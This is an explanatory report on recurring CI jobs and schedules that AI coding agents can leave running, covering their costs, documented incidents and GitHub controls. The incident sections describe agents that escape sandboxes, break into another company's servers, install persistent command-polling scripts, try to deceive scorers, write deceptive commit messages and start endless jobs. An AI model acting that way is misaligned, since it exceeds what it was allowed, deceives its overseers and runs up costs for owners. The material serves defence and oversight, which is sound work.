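If a platform reads schedules only from the default branch, deleting the file from that branch normally stops them. According to *Scheduled Workflows*, from Copia, a service that hosts code for industrial machines, each push to the default branch replaces the registered schedules with those in the new commit, so a push that deletes a schedule also unregisters it. Switching off the repository's build service only pauses the schedules, because Copia keeps their database entries. The jobs resume when someone switches the service back on, perhaps for an unrelated reason.

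If only the database entry is deleted, the schedule can return as long as the file is still on the main branch. Forgejo's *[ACTIONS] on.schedule* explains that the software checks that branch whenever it receives an event and recreates the scheduled events from what it finds.

In Azure Pipelines, each branch has its own copy of the schedule, so deleting the schedule from the main branch leaves it active on any other branch whose file still lists that branch. Schedules in the pipeline's settings page override those in the file. An operator who sees only the settings-page schedule running might delete it and assume that no others remain. The next push can then activate a schedule in the file that had been dormant for years.

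CircleCI's *Migrate scheduled workflows to schedule triggers* tells users to create the new trigger and then remove the old schedule from the file. The repository then contains no cron line, which can also mislead people, because the schedule is now stored in CircleCI and someone has to delete the trigger there.

With infrastructure as code, the file and the live object are separate things, and the result depends on the tool's settings and records:

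| Tool | Someone removes the declaration from the repository | Someone deletes the live object by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Argo CD, automated synchronisation with default settings | The object stays, and Argo CD reports that it no longer matches the repository | The object stays away until the next synchronisation, such as after a new commit |
| Argo CD, with pruning and self-healing switched on | Argo CD deletes the object | Argo CD recreates the object, usually within seconds |
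| Terraform | The next apply deletes the object, if the state still lists it | The next apply recreates the object |

Argo CD can delete objects that are no longer in the repository, which it calls pruning. Pruning is off by default because a mistaken commit could otherwise delete a production database. So if a developer deletes the CronJob file for a nightly test, they may reasonably assume that the test has stopped, but Kubernetes still runs it every night.

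Terraform can delete objects as well as create them, but only those in its state. If someone loses the state or deliberately removes the schedule from it, Terraform stops managing the schedule and leaves it running. The schedule also keeps running if a team retires a project by deleting the Terraform files and the deployment pipeline in one commit, because Terraform never runs again to delete it.

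If an engineer deletes an unknown CronJob from the cluster by hand, Argo CD may recreate it, because the tool does not distinguish a deliberate deletion from a fault. The engineer has to remove the declaration from the repository first, let Argo CD synchronise, and then check that the live object has gone.

### Which designs leave the operator most exposed

Among the build services, a multibranch Jenkins pipeline is the least restrictive for an agent that can only commit files. The schedule can start from the agent's own branch without a merge, and by default it continues even if no person's account remains active. Azure Pipelines also allows a schedule to start before a merge, although its rule about unchanged code stops many abandoned jobs. On both services, a review at merge time is too late to prevent the schedule from starting.

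Forgejo and Gitea are safer at the start because a schedule has no effect until it reaches the default branch. But the schedule then runs under a system account, so no one's departure will end it. GitLab is the most restrictive of the five because a person or program must create the schedule outside the repository, and the schedule depends on an identifiable owner.

That ranking holds only while nothing else turns committed files into API calls. A team on GitLab with an automatic Terraform pipeline has a repository-stored schedule in practice, whatever the form requires. The most exposed arrangement is a controller that automatically applies every merged file but doesn't prune, because an agent's commit can start a job that keeps running after a later commit deletes the file. The operator then has to look for leftover jobs in the cluster, since the current files no longer define them.

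## Why does the session's budget not cover the job?

A developer who gives an agent a $20 budget can see at the end of the session how much the agent spent. If the agent committed a schedule, most of the scheduled runs are still to come and will be billed to other accounts. The session's meters stop when it closes, and the meters on later runs don't record which session created the schedule.

### The meters on each side

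| Meter | When it counts | What it counts | Whose limit or bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens, or their price | During the session | The agent's calls to its model | The person or company that runs the agent |
| Sandbox time | During the session | Time until the sandbox closes | The person or company that runs the agent |
| Processor time | During the session | Computing inside the sandbox | The person or company that runs the agent |
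| Runner minutes | During each later run | The machine time of every job | The repository's owner |
| Model account behind a stored API key | During each later run | Model calls that the workflow makes | The owner of the key |
| Cloud charges | During each later run, and afterwards if the run leaves something switched on | Servers, storage and data transfer | The owner of the cloud account |

GitHub charges runner minutes to the repository's owner, so anyone with write access can start runs at the owner's expense. Suppose a contractor pays for a session in which their agent adds the nightly upload test to a client's repository. The client then pays for every nightly run after the session. If the workflow also calls a language model with an API key that the client's research team stored as a secret, the research team pays for those calls.

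A GitHub customer can't set a budget for one agent session and everything that follows from it. According to GitHub's *Budgets and alerts*, a budget can apply to an enterprise, an organisation, a cost centre (a part of a company whose spending GitHub tracks separately), a repository or a user. Budgets for single users cover only AI credits, the unit in which GitHub bills its Copilot products.

A Copilot code review in a private repository uses runner minutes as well as AI credits, so an organisation's GitHub Actions bill can include both an agent's own work and the scheduled runs. The total shows how many minutes the organisation used, but not which session led to them.

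An operator could track the costs of a session and the jobs it created together. In 2024, according to cloudonaut's *How to reduce costs for GitHub Actions?*, GitHub's downloadable usage report gave the date, repository, username, workflow file and minutes for each entry. The repository's history shows which commit added each workflow file, and the agent's log can show which session made that commit. By joining these records, the operator could charge a job's minutes to the session that created it. Model calls would need a separate API key for each job, because a shared key mixes their costs. Even then, the operator would not know the session's final cost, because the total would keep growing until somebody stopped the job.

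### What the job can cost

The later cost depends on how often the job runs and what each run uses:

> later cost = number of runs × (minutes per run × price per minute + other spending per run)
>
> number of runs = time until someone stops the job ÷ interval between runs

In a hypothetical example, a session with a $20 cap leaves behind an hourly job. Each run takes 10 minutes and spends $0.50 on model calls. In 30 days, the job runs 720 times and uses 7,200 runner minutes and $360 of model calls.

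GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* lists a standard two-core Linux machine at $0.006 per minute, so the 7,200 minutes cost $43.20. This brings the total to $403.20, about 20 times the session's $20 cap. Each run costs $0.56, so the job passes the cap on its 36th run, after about a day and a half.

The next table compares that job with the nightly upload test, assuming the test takes two minutes and calls no model. It also shows the example job running every five minutes, GitHub's minimum interval, which is 288 runs a day.

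| Job | Runs in 30 days | Runner charge | Model calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload test, nightly | 30 | $0.36 | $0 | $0.36 |
| Example job, hourly | 720 | $43.20 | $360 | $403.20 |
| Example job, every five minutes | 8,640 | $518.40 | $4,320 | $4,838.40 |

A forgotten nightly test costs less than $5 a year. Jobs become expensive when they run often or buy something on each run. The total for the job scheduled every five minutes is a maximum, because GitHub may drop some runs, and a concurrency group with the default settings would let only about half of them finish.

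Whoever writes the workflow file's `runs-on` line determines the price per minute by choosing from the machines that the owner has made available. The hourly job would cost $14.40 a month on a one-core Linux machine and $446.40 on a standard Mac. It would cost $1,814.40 on a 96-core Linux machine, the largest that GitHub lists for that system, but only organisations on certain paid plans can use that machine.

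GitHub rounds each job up to a whole minute. A check that takes 10 seconds and runs every five minutes runs for a total of 24 hours over 30 days, but GitHub counts 8,640 minutes, or 144 hours. If a workflow divides its work among several short jobs, GitHub rounds up each of them. A failed run also uses minutes up to the point where it failed.

Several exceptions reduce the runner charge, sometimes to nothing, but none reduces the $360 of model calls. Standard runners are free in public repositories, and GitHub doesn't charge for self-hosted runners, although their owner still pays for the machine. GitHub (2025) argued for charging $0.002 a minute for self-hosted runners, but its current billing documentation still lists them as free. In a private repository on GitHub's Team plan, which includes 3,000 free minutes a month, the hourly job would cost $25.20 in runner charges if nothing else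 used those minutes.

Prices also change over the life of a scheduled job. GitHub (2026) cut its runner prices by up to 39% on 1 January. Cloudonaut (2024) reported a standard Linux rate of $0.008 a minute, a third more than today's.

The hardest quantity to estimate is how long the job will keep running before someone stops it. The workflow file sets the interval between runs, a trial run shows how many minutes each one takes, and GitHub publishes the price, so a reviewer can work out the monthly cost. But an ordinary schedule has no end date, so the total cost remains unknown. A lease would cap the total, because the number of runs before it expired would be known in advance.

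### What account-level budgets stop

Owners can limit the later runs through the accounts that pay for them. On GitHub, if the account has no payment method, further use is blocked once the monthly allowance is gone. The free plan allows 2,000 minutes a month, so the hourly job would stop after 200 runs, or a little over eight days. By then, its model calls would have cost $100.

If the account has a payment method, a budget may produce only a warning. According to GitHub's *Setting up budgets to control spending on metered products*, GitHub blocks use at the limit only if the owner has selected "Stop usage when budget limit is reached". Otherwise it sends an email and the runs continue. Owners can also ask for alerts at 75%, 90% and 100% of the budget.

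GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* explains that a user-level budget for Copilot AI credits always blocks further use at the limit. A company could therefore have a firm limit on each developer's use of the agent but only an email alert for the scheduled jobs that the agent commits.

A budget that does stop usage affects everyone who shares it. In GitHub's example, an organisation uses up its $50 Actions budget, and GitHub blocks all members from using its hosted runners until the next billing cycle or until someone raises the budget. If the example job ran every five minutes and the organisation had already used its included minutes, the job alone would exhaust that budget in under three days. A colleague doing unrelated work then couldn't use a GitHub-hosted runner to test an urgent repair.

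The hourly version, by contrast, would never reach the $50 limit alone, because its runner charge is $43.20 a month and the $360 of model calls doesn't count towards GitHub's total. In a public repository the runner charge is zero, so a GitHub budget in dollars gives no protection. To limit spending on model calls, the owner has to set a limit on the model account, preferably with a key that only this job uses.

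A budget for a single repository limits the damage, because an unwanted job can then block only that repository's builds. Any organisation-wide budget still applies, and GitHub blocks use as soon as either budget runs out, if that budget has the stop option on. A new budget also doesn't count earlier spending, so someone who discovers an expensive job mid-month and sets a $50 limit may still receive a bill for more than $50.

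The workflow file stays on the default branch after the limit is reached, so the job can start again when the next billing cycle begins. The owner may lose a fixed sum every month and have builds blocked for the last several days of it, until somebody finds the file.

Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud service, can also set a budget and receive alerts by email, but they have to configure a further step to stop anything. AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, in the edition for the company's European cloud, describes actions that start automatically or after a person approves them. An action can apply a policy that restricts what users of the account may do, or target particular servers and databases. A policy that forbids new resources can keep a scheduled job from creating another server, but it doesn't switch off the servers that earlier runs created.

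These actions also come late because AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. In 12 hours, an hourly job runs 12 times and one that runs every five minutes runs 144 times, so an owner who wants to stop spending at $500 has to set the threshold lower. AWS offers an add-on called Budget Controls that sends an email at 80% of the budget and takes an action the owner chooses at 90%, but the owner has to install it.

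### What scheduled runs cost in practice

Researchers have measured scheduled runs on GitHub Actions, mostly in workflows that people wrote. *Resource Usage and Optimization Opportunities in Workflows of GitHub Actions* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) covers 1.3 million runs with 3.7 million jobs in 952 repositories. It puts the cost at $504 a year for the average repository on a paid plan, at prices from before the 2026 cut. Scheduled workflows used 15.5% of the resources. If the share was the same in paid repositories, schedules cost the average one about $78 a year.

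Bouzenia and Pradel also estimated the savings from simple changes to the platform, such as switching off schedules in inactive repositories. Depending on the change, the affected workflows would use between 1.1% and 31.6% less execution time.

Scheduled runs accounted for about 33.9% of execution time in a later and broader sample, more than twice the earlier figure. *Environmental Impact of CI/CD Pipelines* (Saavedra, Mendes and Ferreira, 2025) covers 2,226,729 runs from 18,683 randomly selected public repositories that used GitHub Actions in 2024. The difference may come from the samples, since a random selection includes many small projects and forks. In forks, scheduled runs accounted for 61.5% of the time.

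Saavedra and colleagues also measured how much scheduled work continued after people had stopped changing the code. They called a repository inactive if a job ran more than 30 days after the last push and no push had followed by the time they collected the data. Inactive repositories accounted for about 10.9% of scheduled execution time, or 3.7% of all execution time. Half of them had gone at least 305 days without a push. This time was not necessarily wasted, because a finished project can publish daily data without any change to its code.

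One of their cases was a fork of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Someone had switched on the fork's scheduled workflows, which used 626 hours of machine time in 2024 before GitHub's 60-day rule stopped them. The same time on a standard Linux runner in a private repository would cost about $225 today. Because the fork was public, its owner received no bill that might have drawn attention to the job.

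The most recent figures come from *GHARuns*, a July 2026 dataset by Talebzadeh Bardsiri, Mens and Decan that covers 71.7 million runs in 45,989 public repositories between February and June 2026. About 5.5 million runs, or 7.6%, were scheduled. This doesn't contradict the larger shares in the other studies, because this figure counts runs rather than machine time, and scheduled runs may last longer than average. The dataset leaves out repositories with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) or no commit since March 2025, where forgotten jobs are most likely.

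Of those scheduled runs, 11.8% failed, or about 4,400 a day. A nightly test can fail because it found a problem, as it should, but if a job fails every night for months, probably nobody is reading the results. Bouzenia and Pradel proposed that GitHub deactivate a schedule after a set number of consecutive failures. This would stop broken jobs but not the upload test, which could pass every night for years after people stopped using the feature it tests.

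None of these studies separates schedules that agents wrote from those that people wrote. They also measure runner use but not model calls, which make up most of the cost in the $20 example. Model calls for that hourly job would cost $4,380 a year, almost nine times the average cost that Bouzenia and Pradel found for a paid repository.

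## Have AI agents left recurring jobs behind?

The clearest evidence that agents leave recurring jobs behind comes from *Agents of Chaos*, the Discord experiment in which agents set up endless jobs by running commands on their own machines. There is less evidence about schedules that agents commit. Reports on a July 2026 security incident also describe code that kept running after the agents stopped, though cron didn't start that code.

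### Endless jobs on the agents' own machines

For the experiment, researchers ran six agents on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, email, stored memory and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that stayed on day and night. The agents could run any command on their machines, and some had administrator rights. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers looked for weaknesses in the agents, and many approached agents that belonged to someone else.

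The tests of endless loops began with a false alarm. Two agents appeared to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop with four requests to the agents Ash and Flux, all from people who didn't own them.

| Request | What the agents did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Keep checking for recently changed files until nothing changes | Ash checked at increasing intervals | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
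| Write the time of each check into a file, and watch that file for signs that it is out of date | Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it | Neither script had a stopping condition |
| Compare notes on recent projects | Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself | Flux ended the conversation after about six minutes |
| Answer each of the other agent's messages with thoughts and a further question | Ash and Flux talked to each other, and Flux set up a cron job to look for new messages | The conversation lasted at least nine days, and the cron job had no end date |

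After starting the two scripts, Ash announced that the set-up was complete. The participant asked what would happen with ten files instead of one. Ash listed wasted resources, conflicts over files and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later, but it left both running and offered to build a larger version. So an agent can correctly describe the risks of endless jobs without stopping the ones it has started. An owner who wants to know whether a job will stop should look for its stopping condition rather than rely on the agent's general advice.

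The participant's first request included a stopping point, and Ash kept to it. The requests for monitoring and for relayed messages had no stopping point, and the agents didn't add one. Four trials are too few to establish a rule, but they are consistent with the flaky-test case.

The nine-day conversation used few tokens, about 60,000 in total or at most 6,700 a day. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that all four attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing, but this is hard to reconcile with the first, which ended sensibly within minutes. The expansion of the work is a better reason for concern. A participant opened the conversation by asking how agents coordinate, and Ash and Flux went on to design a coordination protocol that nobody had requested.

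The experiment also provides evidence that agents do not readily schedule work for themselves. OpenClaw lets them do so with an ordinary cron job or with a heartbeat, in which the software wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to follow a checklist in a text file. The heartbeat resembles a committed schedule because the agent can edit that file and a separate program repeatedly acts on what it wrote.

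An agent could have used either method to continue a long task, such as setting up an email account, while its owner was away. The researchers were surprised that the agents rarely or never did so without explicit instructions. Ash kept asking people for directions even when told to act autonomously.

Technical faults may account for part of this. Scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, and for the first few days some agents, including Ash, had no working cron function. The researchers installed a newer version of OpenClaw during the study, on 10 February, but still didn't see agents schedule their own work unprompted. Flux certainly created a cron job with no end date, but because of these faults the job may not have run.

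The study was exploratory. Its participants tried to provoke failures, and one case was enough to show that a failure was possible, so the results don't indicate how often agents create endless jobs in normal use. Ash and Flux ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took no part in these four attempts.

Unlike a commit-only agent, these agents could also start processes directly, and those processes depended on a virtual machine that the owner could delete. Because the machines were always on, the scripts outlasted the tasks that led to them but not, strictly speaking, the agents' sessions.

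### What agents' pull requests show

The best available evidence on agents that work through commits comes from public pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents from 116,211 GitHub repositories. It includes the comments, reviews, commits and related issues for a subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Ghaleb's figures on changes to build configuration come from this subset.

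Only 1.1% of the file changes Ghaleb examined (7,817 of 711,923) affected build configuration. The study's abstract gives 3.25%, but that figure covers all files in YAML, a text format used for workflows and many other kinds of configuration. Ten projects accounted for about a third of the changes to YAML files, and 47% of the projects had only one pull request that touched such a file.

On average, maintainers merged such changes slightly less often than others, but the rates for individual agents give a different picture. The following table combines Ghaleb's rates with the number of pull requests per agent from *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of the same subset:

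| Agent | Pull requests in the subset | Merged, with a change to build configuration | Merged, without such a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 77.01% | 82.89% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 58.67% | 40.92% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 63.37% | 52.52% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 60.00% | 65.74% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 61.02% | 58.90% |

Maintainers merged Copilot's and Devin's pull requests more often when the pull requests changed build configuration. The differences for Cursor and Claude Code weren't statistically significant. Codex produced about 65% of the subset and had the highest merge rates, so the averages mostly reflect its results. For every agent, maintainers merged more than half of the pull requests that contained a workflow change, so these results don't show that maintainers are generally wary of such changes.

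Ghaleb's figures don't count schedules separately, but they do limit how many of the agents' pull requests could have added one through build configuration files. Maintainers merged 1,615 pull requests that changed these files, 4.8% of those Ghaleb compared. The share that added a schedule is probably much lower, since people also edit workflow files to update a software version, add a test or correct an error.

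Ghaleb also found that builds succeeded about equally often for pull requests that changed the configuration (75.59%) and those that didn't (74.87%). These builds were runs associated with the pull requests, whereas a nightly test on GitHub starts only after the merge. The figures are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent's schedule worked, or whether anyone still needed it a year later.

Ogenrwot and colleagues did find schedules, but they studied only workflows that start coding agents. People may have written some of those workflows, and the study leaves out scheduled jobs that agents wrote for other purposes, such as nightly tests. Its count therefore can't fill the gap in Ghaleb's count.

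A researcher could fill this gap with existing data by selecting the merged pull requests that added a clock trigger, reading the related issue and discussion to find out whether anyone had asked for a recurring job, and then checking whether the schedule was still on the default branch. This would be easiest for Copilot, because a maintainer assigns it a GitHub issue, which records the request. Devin takes its tasks through Slack or a web page, so the repository may not contain the original instruction.

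Even that study would describe popular open-source projects as they were in 2025. Ghaleb used an edition of the data from 28 October that year, and agents have since become more capable of long tasks. The data also leaves out private company repositories, where an unwanted job costs its owner money.

### Code that kept working after the agents stopped

Incident investigators can sometimes see an agent's reasoning, which pull requests don't show. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit known software flaws. The agents' sandboxes were supposed to isolate them from the internet, but some agents got out through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

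METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts from these tests. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the agents' recorded reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through Artifactory, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to deceive the program that scored their answers.

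Agents shared the goal of learning how the scorer worked, and it is clear from the record that they set up what METR calls trip-wires for this purpose. Submitting an answer activated an agent's trip-wire, which sent information to the other agents after the first agent had stopped running. However, a trip-wire responded to a single event and didn't keep running on a schedule.

Agents also continued their work beyond one session by handing it to other agents. One agent sent its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more budget left, reasoning that the newer agent could "take over research". The project could then continue beyond the first agent's budget, and the second agent went on to direct hundreds of others.

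OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes something closer to a recurring job. After gaining access to Hugging Face's servers, an agent installed a script that checked a file in a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results. The script ran on Hugging Face's machines, so closing the agent's sandbox at OpenAI would not by itself have stopped it.

This script worked much like a small build service, because agents wrote to a shared file and a program elsewhere read the file and ran its contents. The agents had to break into the servers to install that program. In an ordinary software project, the owner has already connected a build service to the repository, so an agent with only commit access can use it without breaking in.

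Agents can also resume earlier work when nothing has been running in the meantime. During the wider incident, agents created administrator accounts in Artifactory, installed plug-ins that could run commands and obtained access tokens valid for a year. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A search for leftover schedules would not have found these files or tokens.

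Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release, and the tests ran without the company's usual safeguards. In later experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. METR's account is weaker because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the very long transcripts, and they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' errors.

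*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published a month before its incident report, describes other problems with a long-running model, but none in which an agent set up a job to continue after a run. In the nearest case, OpenAI had told the model to post its benchmark results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and then opened the pull request in the public repository.

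OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it. The agent's work kept having effects because people chose to use it, not because a scheduler ran it. The case is still relevant to committed schedules because the agent reached a repository its operator had not meant it to write to.

### Workflow files and stolen credentials

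Human attackers have already used committed workflow files to run jobs on build services without authorization. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud infected packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. It searched infected machines for credentials. If it found a GitHub token, it added a workflow file to repositories the token could access, and the workflow sent the repositories' secrets to an outside address.

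In the same month, the security company GitGuardian discovered a campaign it named GhostAction, in which attackers used compromised accounts to push a similar workflow file to hundreds of repositories. In both attacks, a push could start the workflow, so neither depended on a schedule. The attacks are evidence that the route works, but not of what AI agents tend to do with it.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident used this route too. According to OpenAI, on 13 July they used a stolen key to change a private source repository at Hugging Face and open a draft pull request. This triggered the repository's build workflow, which ran code that sent a network signal, even though nobody merged the pull request.

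The agent gave its commit a harmless-sounding but inaccurate message. One of METR's AI agents summarised the transcript without making clear that the pull request was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the summary substantially misleading. Investigators who want to know why a workflow file exists should therefore check the commit message and any AI-written summary against the change itself and the session's record.

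### Which origins have documented examples

The table gives the closest case for each of the four origins of a recurring job and shows how that case differs from a schedule that an agent commits. It lists the attacker's two methods separately.

| Origin | Closest documented case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A person asked for the job | Scheduled workflows that start coding agents, in the data of Ogenrwot and colleagues | Evidence that an agent wrote the schedule |
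| The agent was careless | Ash's two scripts and Flux's cron job | A committed file |
| An attacker planted text for the agent to read | None | Any example of a recurring job |
| An attacker used stolen credentials | Shai-Hulud and GhostAction | A clock trigger and an agent's involvement |
| The agent pursued a goal after its session | The trip-wires in the Hugging Face incident | A recurring job and a committed file |

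The jobs that Ash and Flux created are hard to classify because the people who asked for continuing activity didn't own the agents. *Agents of Chaos* treats the relay request as a form of attack on the owner's resources. Still, the agents' own conduct is best described as careless, since nobody had told Ash to use endless scripts and Flux could have given its cron job an end date.

There appears to be no documented case of an agent committing a schedule carelessly, under the influence of planted text, or in pursuit of its own goal. For carelessness, this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. A nightly test that nobody requested looks like ordinary automation, costs very little, and gives no one a reason to write an incident report. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, by contrast, investigators read its transcripts. The most harmless leftover schedules may therefore be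 the most common and the least likely to be reported publicly.

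## What can stop a new schedule before its first run?

On GitHub, several controls can stop a new schedule before its first run. Some keep the workflow file out of the repository, some restrict the merge, and others apply when a run is due. The table lists them in the order they apply.

| Gate | What it checks | Who can change it | Does it cover a clock-triggered run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token permission | Whether the credential may write workflow files | Whoever grants the credential | Only by keeping the file out |
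| Path restriction | Which files a push changes | Administrators | Only by keeping the file out |
| Branch protection and required owners | Whether the right people approved the merge | Administrators | Yes, because schedules run only from the default branch |
| Approval of the run | Whether a person agreed to run a pull request's workflows | Repository administrators | No |
| Workflow execution protections | Who or what started a run | Administrators | The preview documentation doesn't say |
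| Automatic hold | Signs that a run is malicious | GitHub | The announcement doesn't say |

### Keeping the file out of a push

Permission to write workflow files covers every kind of edit, so a developer who grants it to let an agent update a version number also lets the agent add a nightly run. The user who authorises an app or creates a token decides whether to grant the permission, or the account owner does when installing a GitHub App, so a repository's administrator may not know which developers' agents have it.

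Limited token permissions seem to have protected some repositories during an attack in November 2026. Using stolen credentials, the attackers opened harmless test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), and their credential-stealing code ran in more than 1,800. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that they pushed workflows only where the token had sufficient permissions and the repository's settings allowed the workflow to run. Neither article separates the effect of permissions from that of other settings.

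The attackers also had a method that doesn't require changing a workflow file. In some cases they attached their code to `npm install`, a command that many workflows already run to install a JavaScript project's packages. An agent without the permission could likewise edit the upload test.

A path restriction rejects any push that changes files in a chosen directory, whatever the credential allows. Administrators set it in a ruleset, a group of rules that GitHub can apply to one repository, several, or a whole enterprise. They can also exempt particular users from push rules, and an agent that works through an exempt developer's account is exempt too.

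This restriction applies on every branch, so it also stops workflows that would run on a push before anyone had reviewed them. Azure Pipelines and Jenkins can both start a schedule from an unmerged branch of a GitHub repository, so a team that uses either service can add its pipeline file to the restricted paths. However, the agent can then no longer do routine maintenance on the restricted files, and a person has to make each change.

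### Who has to accept the merge

Copilot cloud agent can't mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The person who asked for the work can't approve it either. When the pull request comes from a scheduled Copilot automation, the person who created the automation can't approve it. GitHub also subjects the agent to the repository's branch protections and lets it push to only one branch, normally a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`.

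The ban on approving matters only if the repository requires an approval. Without that rule, the developer who asked for the flaky-test repair can merge the result without anyone else reviewing it. A developer who works alone is in this position by default, so their own reading of the change is the only check on the schedule.

Branch protection can demand more. A file called CODEOWNERS assigns parts of a repository to people or teams, and administrators can require an owner's approval before a merge. These two lines give a build team control over the workflow directory and over the ownership file itself:

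```text
/.github/workflows/    @example-org/build-team
/.github/CODEOWNERS    @example-org/build-team
```

GitHub reads the ownership file from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't remove its own required owner. Administrators can get much the same protection by adding the required reviewer rule to a ruleset and naming a team that must review changes to certain files. The *March '26 enterprise roundup* (2026) lists that rule as generally available. The rule suits an organisation with hundreds of repositories, because nobody has to maintain an ownership file in each one.

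Requiring an owner's approval is the most dependable way to stop a new schedule on GitHub, because a schedule has no effect until it reaches the default branch. But this requirement applies only to changes in the paths listed in the ownership file, so a later rewrite of the upload test doesn't need the build team's approval unless the file also covers the code that scheduled jobs call.

Some repositories rely on automated checks instead of human approval, which is a weaker safeguard. In the November attack, the malicious script forged passing status checks to get past branch protection, according to Help Net Security.

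### Approving a test run and accepting a schedule

By default, GitHub Actions workflows don't run on Copilot's pull requests until a user with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares Copilot to an outside contributor to an open-source project. On 13 March 2026, GitHub let repository administrators turn off this approval step because waiting for it delays test results.

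In the flaky-test case, a colleague opens Copilot's pull request and sees the button. Clicking it starts the workflows that respond to pull requests, such as the project's ordinary tests. It doesn't start the nightly run, because that runs on a schedule and its file isn't on the default branch yet. The ordinary tests pass, GitHub shows green marks, and the colleague merges the pull request. Those marks don't cover the new schedule, which has never run.

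The two decisions call for different questions:

| | Approving the test run | Accepting the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| What the person permits | Runs on the current pull request | Every later run until someone or something stops the schedule |
| Which code runs | The proposed change | Whatever is on the default branch each night |
| What to ask first | Is this code safe to run with the access it will have? | Who needs the result, how often, and until when? |
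| How the person agrees | By clicking the button | By merging |

A careful reviewer can decide that a job is safe and still have no reason to want it. GitHub advises reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the workflow directory before approving, because workflows can use secrets and privileged credentials. The upload test uses no stored secrets, so it could easily pass that inspection.

Switching the approval off doesn't activate a schedule on Copilot's branch, because the schedule must still be merged into the default branch. However, GitHub warns that without the approval, unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets. If the default branch is unprotected, code with write access might change it without a pull request. An administrator who wants faster tests should protect the default branch before switching the approval off.

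These rules apply to Copilot because GitHub can recognise it. An agent that works on a developer's own computer with the developer's credentials looks like the developer to GitHub. Its push can start workflows immediately, since anyone with write access can trigger them by default. The operator of such an agent has to rely on limited credentials and on rules that also apply to the developer.

Since July 2025, GitHub has let programs read and change the approval rules for outside contributors' pull requests at the enterprise, organisation and repository levels. These rules concern pull requests, so they don't cover scheduled runs.

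### Policy at the moment a run is due

A rule that GitHub applies at run time could stop a schedule even after a careless merge. Organisations have long been able to restrict which workflows run or disable Actions altogether, though both controls are broad. GitHub (2025) exempted the standard set-up of its code scanner from the restrictions, so it now stops only if Actions is disabled. Disabling Actions stops a nightly test, along with every other test and deployment that uses the service.

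GitHub released a more selective control, workflow execution protections, in public preview on 18 June 2026 and had made it generally available by late September. Administrators write an allow list for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise, and GitHub checks it before each run. The workflow file can't override the list, so an agent that can only commit can't loosen it.

GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, the documentation for the preview, describes two kinds of rule. Actor rules control who can trigger workflows, and can refer to individual users, roles such as administrator, GitHub Apps or Copilot. An organisation can therefore let someone contribute code without letting them start builds. Event rules control which triggers can start a run, so a team could permit pushes and pull requests while blocking manual starts.

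The documentation lists `push`, `pull_request`, `pull_request_target` and `workflow_dispatch` as examples of events. It doesn't mention `schedule`, either as an event that administrators can restrict or as an exception. Because the feature is an allow list, a rule that permits only pushes and pull requests might block scheduled runs, but the documentation doesn't confirm this.

It also doesn't explain which account an actor rule checks when a schedule starts a run. GitHub records an actor for every scheduled run, and the rule may check that account. A rule against Copilot could then miss a schedule that Copilot wrote, because the recorded actor may be a person. A rule based on roles could also block a useful security scan after the scan's recorded actor moved to a role that the rule doesn't allow. If GitHub instead exempts scheduled runs because nobody starts them, actor rules can't stop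 them.

Owners can safely test whether event rules cover schedules. In evaluate mode, GitHub lets every run proceed and lists the ones a rule would have blocked, according to its security plans for 2026. An owner with a harmless nightly job could create an event rule in this mode that allows only pushes and pull requests, then check the list the next morning. If the job ran and is listed, event rules cover schedules. If it ran but isn't listed, the owner shouldn't count on event rules to block schedules. A similar trial with an actor rule that leaves out the job's recorded actor would help show whether GitHub checks that identity for scheduled runs.

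If event rules cover schedules, an organisation could block them by default and allow them only in repositories that need them. GitHub lets administrators select repositories by custom properties, which are labels the organisation defines. The block would apply to every scheduled run, including runs from files merged years earlier. But a rule that permits schedules in a repository for one useful job would also permit any new schedule there, because the documented rules apply to actors and events, not individual files.

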